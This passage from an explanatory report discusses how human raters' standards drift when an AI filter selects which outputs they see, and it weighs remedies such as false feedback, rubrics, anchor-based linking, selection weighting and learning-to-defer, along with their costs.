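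Participants' criterion became more lenient, but the evidence that d′ improved was weak. The average time they took to decide that an image had no target rose from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. In a second experiment, with blurred discs that resembled tumours, hits and false alarms both rose and d′ was about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to propose a clinical trial but decided against it.

### False feedback

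Another way to make people flag more is to mislead them about their errors. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schwark sometimes told people they had missed a target when they had correctly reported that there was none. People became more willing to report targets and found more of them. In a simulated breast screening task, Kunar gave people summaries after each block that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. They became so willing to report cancer that the usual low-prevalence effect reversed.

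Honest summaries may be less effective at reducing the shift. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, feedback after each block had no reliable effect on the size of the criterion shift, but all six estimates came from one publication.

False feedback and balanced bursts shift the criterion in the same direction, and both raise false alarms along with hits. But false feedback also requires lying to workers whose pay or job may depend on their scores, and raters who discovered the deception would have good reason to ignore accurate feedback later. A developer therefore has little to gain by choosing false feedback over balanced bursts.

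### Rubrics and fixed examples

A written rubric defines what each score means, and fixed examples illustrate it. The evidence that these methods keep a judge's standard steady is indirect and mixed. Fixed references for both ends of the scale did not prevent the shift in the sweetness experiment, and written definitions of every score did not prevent it in language models. The translators whose scale included descriptions shifted very little, but there was no comparison group using a scale without them, so we can't tell whether the descriptions were the reason.

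Rubrics should help most when they replace a vague category with something a rater can check. For example, "cites a source that does not exist" has less room to widen than "unhelpful" does. But a checklist can leave out much of what makes an answer good, and the lawyers' detailed checklists did poorly at recovering the intended order of quality.

A developer could also keep a borderline example on the screen and ask raters whether each new answer is worse than it, so they don't have to remember where the boundary was. This should work if the answers differ mainly in one quality, since context had little effect when people compared dots with dots. It's less likely to work if raters must weigh accuracy against tone.

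### Correcting the labels afterwards

If the raters' standard has already moved, statistics can sometimes repair the labels. Linking uses anchor items to convert new ratings to the old scale. In the first range-frequency example, a filter changed two answers' ratings from 3.7 and 4.3 to 2.5 and 5.5. If both were anchors, the conversion would be:

old rating = 4 + 0.2 × (new rating − 4)

This correction assumes that the ratings of other answers shifted as much as those of the anchors. In the invented pipeline, a borderline answer's rating fell by 0.2 while an unremarkable one's rose by 2. A developer who used only borderline anchors would add 0.2 to every rating, making the unremarkable answer's rating even more inflated, so the anchors should cover the whole range of answers in the stream. Linking also can't restore a judgment if the rater now weighs accuracy and tone differently than before.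 Scores stretched by adaptive pairing need the separate corrections from school assessment.

Yes-or-no labels contain too little information for such a conversion. If raters instead score how likely each output is to be faulty, the developer can move the cut-off until the same share of anchors scores above it as before. This works as long as the raters still rank outputs in the same order.

Weighting people's labels corrects for the uneven selection of outputs they see. In the invented pipeline with its random share, 381 of the 1,925 answers people see are faulty, or 20%, while the true rate is 5%. People see every uncertain answer but only one in 20 of those the AI rater settled, so each label on a settled answer should count 20 times. With 375 faulty uncertain answers and 6 faulty settled ones, the estimate is then (375 + 6 × 20) / 10,000, or about 5%.

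Weighting works only if the developer knows each output's chance of selection and no output's chance is zero. It also depends on correct labels, and it magnifies some labeling errors. If raters wrongly flagged 2% of the 419 good answers in the random share, the estimated fault rate would rise from 5% to almost 7%.

Learning-to-defer methods change who gets the next case instead of correcting old labels. In Mou and colleagues' tests with image labellers whose performance drifted, allowing for drift raised the accuracy of the whole system by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. The gains were similar when they replayed real people's answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance. But the main version of their system lost less than 0.4 points when it had no information about whether the person had recently been right. Most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern of decline in advance,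 so the approach suits tiredness better than a one-off shift after a new filter.

The method also models a person's accuracy as depending on time, regardless of which cases she receives. But in a filtered pipeline, the system's choice of cases could cause the drift it is meant to avoid. Mou and colleagues add that a system that stops sending someone cases can't detect when her accuracy recovers, and that employers could misuse the records to monitor workers.

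*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit for shifts that a whole team shares. Suppose raters prefer answer A 60% of the time in their usual state and 40% of the time in a shifted one, and half of the labels come from each state. The combined data will show an even split, which describes neither state. The paper makes five testable predictions and plans a pilot study on public models, but has no results yet. It focuses on stress and looks for signs such as intense emotional validation in a model's answers, which could have many causes besides the raters' state.

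According to the paper, public datasets often record when someone made a choice, but they don't reliably identify the rater and usually don't record what the rater had seen before. A developer who wants to study a filter's effect should store four things with every label: the rater, the time, the filter version and the output's chance of being selected. Without these records, nobody can later reconstruct the sequence of outputs each rater saw.

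### Costs and contested judgments

Each remedy requires some of the effort that the filter saved. In the invented pipeline, the filter spares people 8,500 of 10,000 judgments. The table shows how much of that saving would remain if the developer copied the proportions used in the studies above.

| Measure | Extra judgments | Saving that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Known cases at 2.9% of the stream | 45 | 99% |
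| Random 5% share of all answers | 425 | 95% |
| Bursts, 40 cases for every 100 | 600 | 93% |
| Known faults, 71 for every 100 ordinary answers, as in Chen and Howe's test | About 1,100 | 87% |

This extra work looks small because this filter removes 85% of the original workload. If a filter sent people half of all answers, bursts at the same rate would cancel 40% of the work saved. The table also leaves out the work of preparing the cases and any slowdown in the raters' ordinary work.

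Feedback on bursts and known cases also requires answers that people trust. *When experience does not promote expertise* notes that if the truth about each ID were known, nobody would need a human screener. For invented references or coding errors, developers can create known answers by planting the faults themselves. But when people disagree about whether a joke is offensive, feedback would teach raters to agree with whoever wrote the answer key.

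Anchors can show that a team flags more jokes than it did in spring, and linking can convert its scores to the spring scale, but neither can show that the spring standard was better. The raters may have become needlessly strict because the filter removed the worst jokes, or they may have noticed a kind of harm that they used to overlook.
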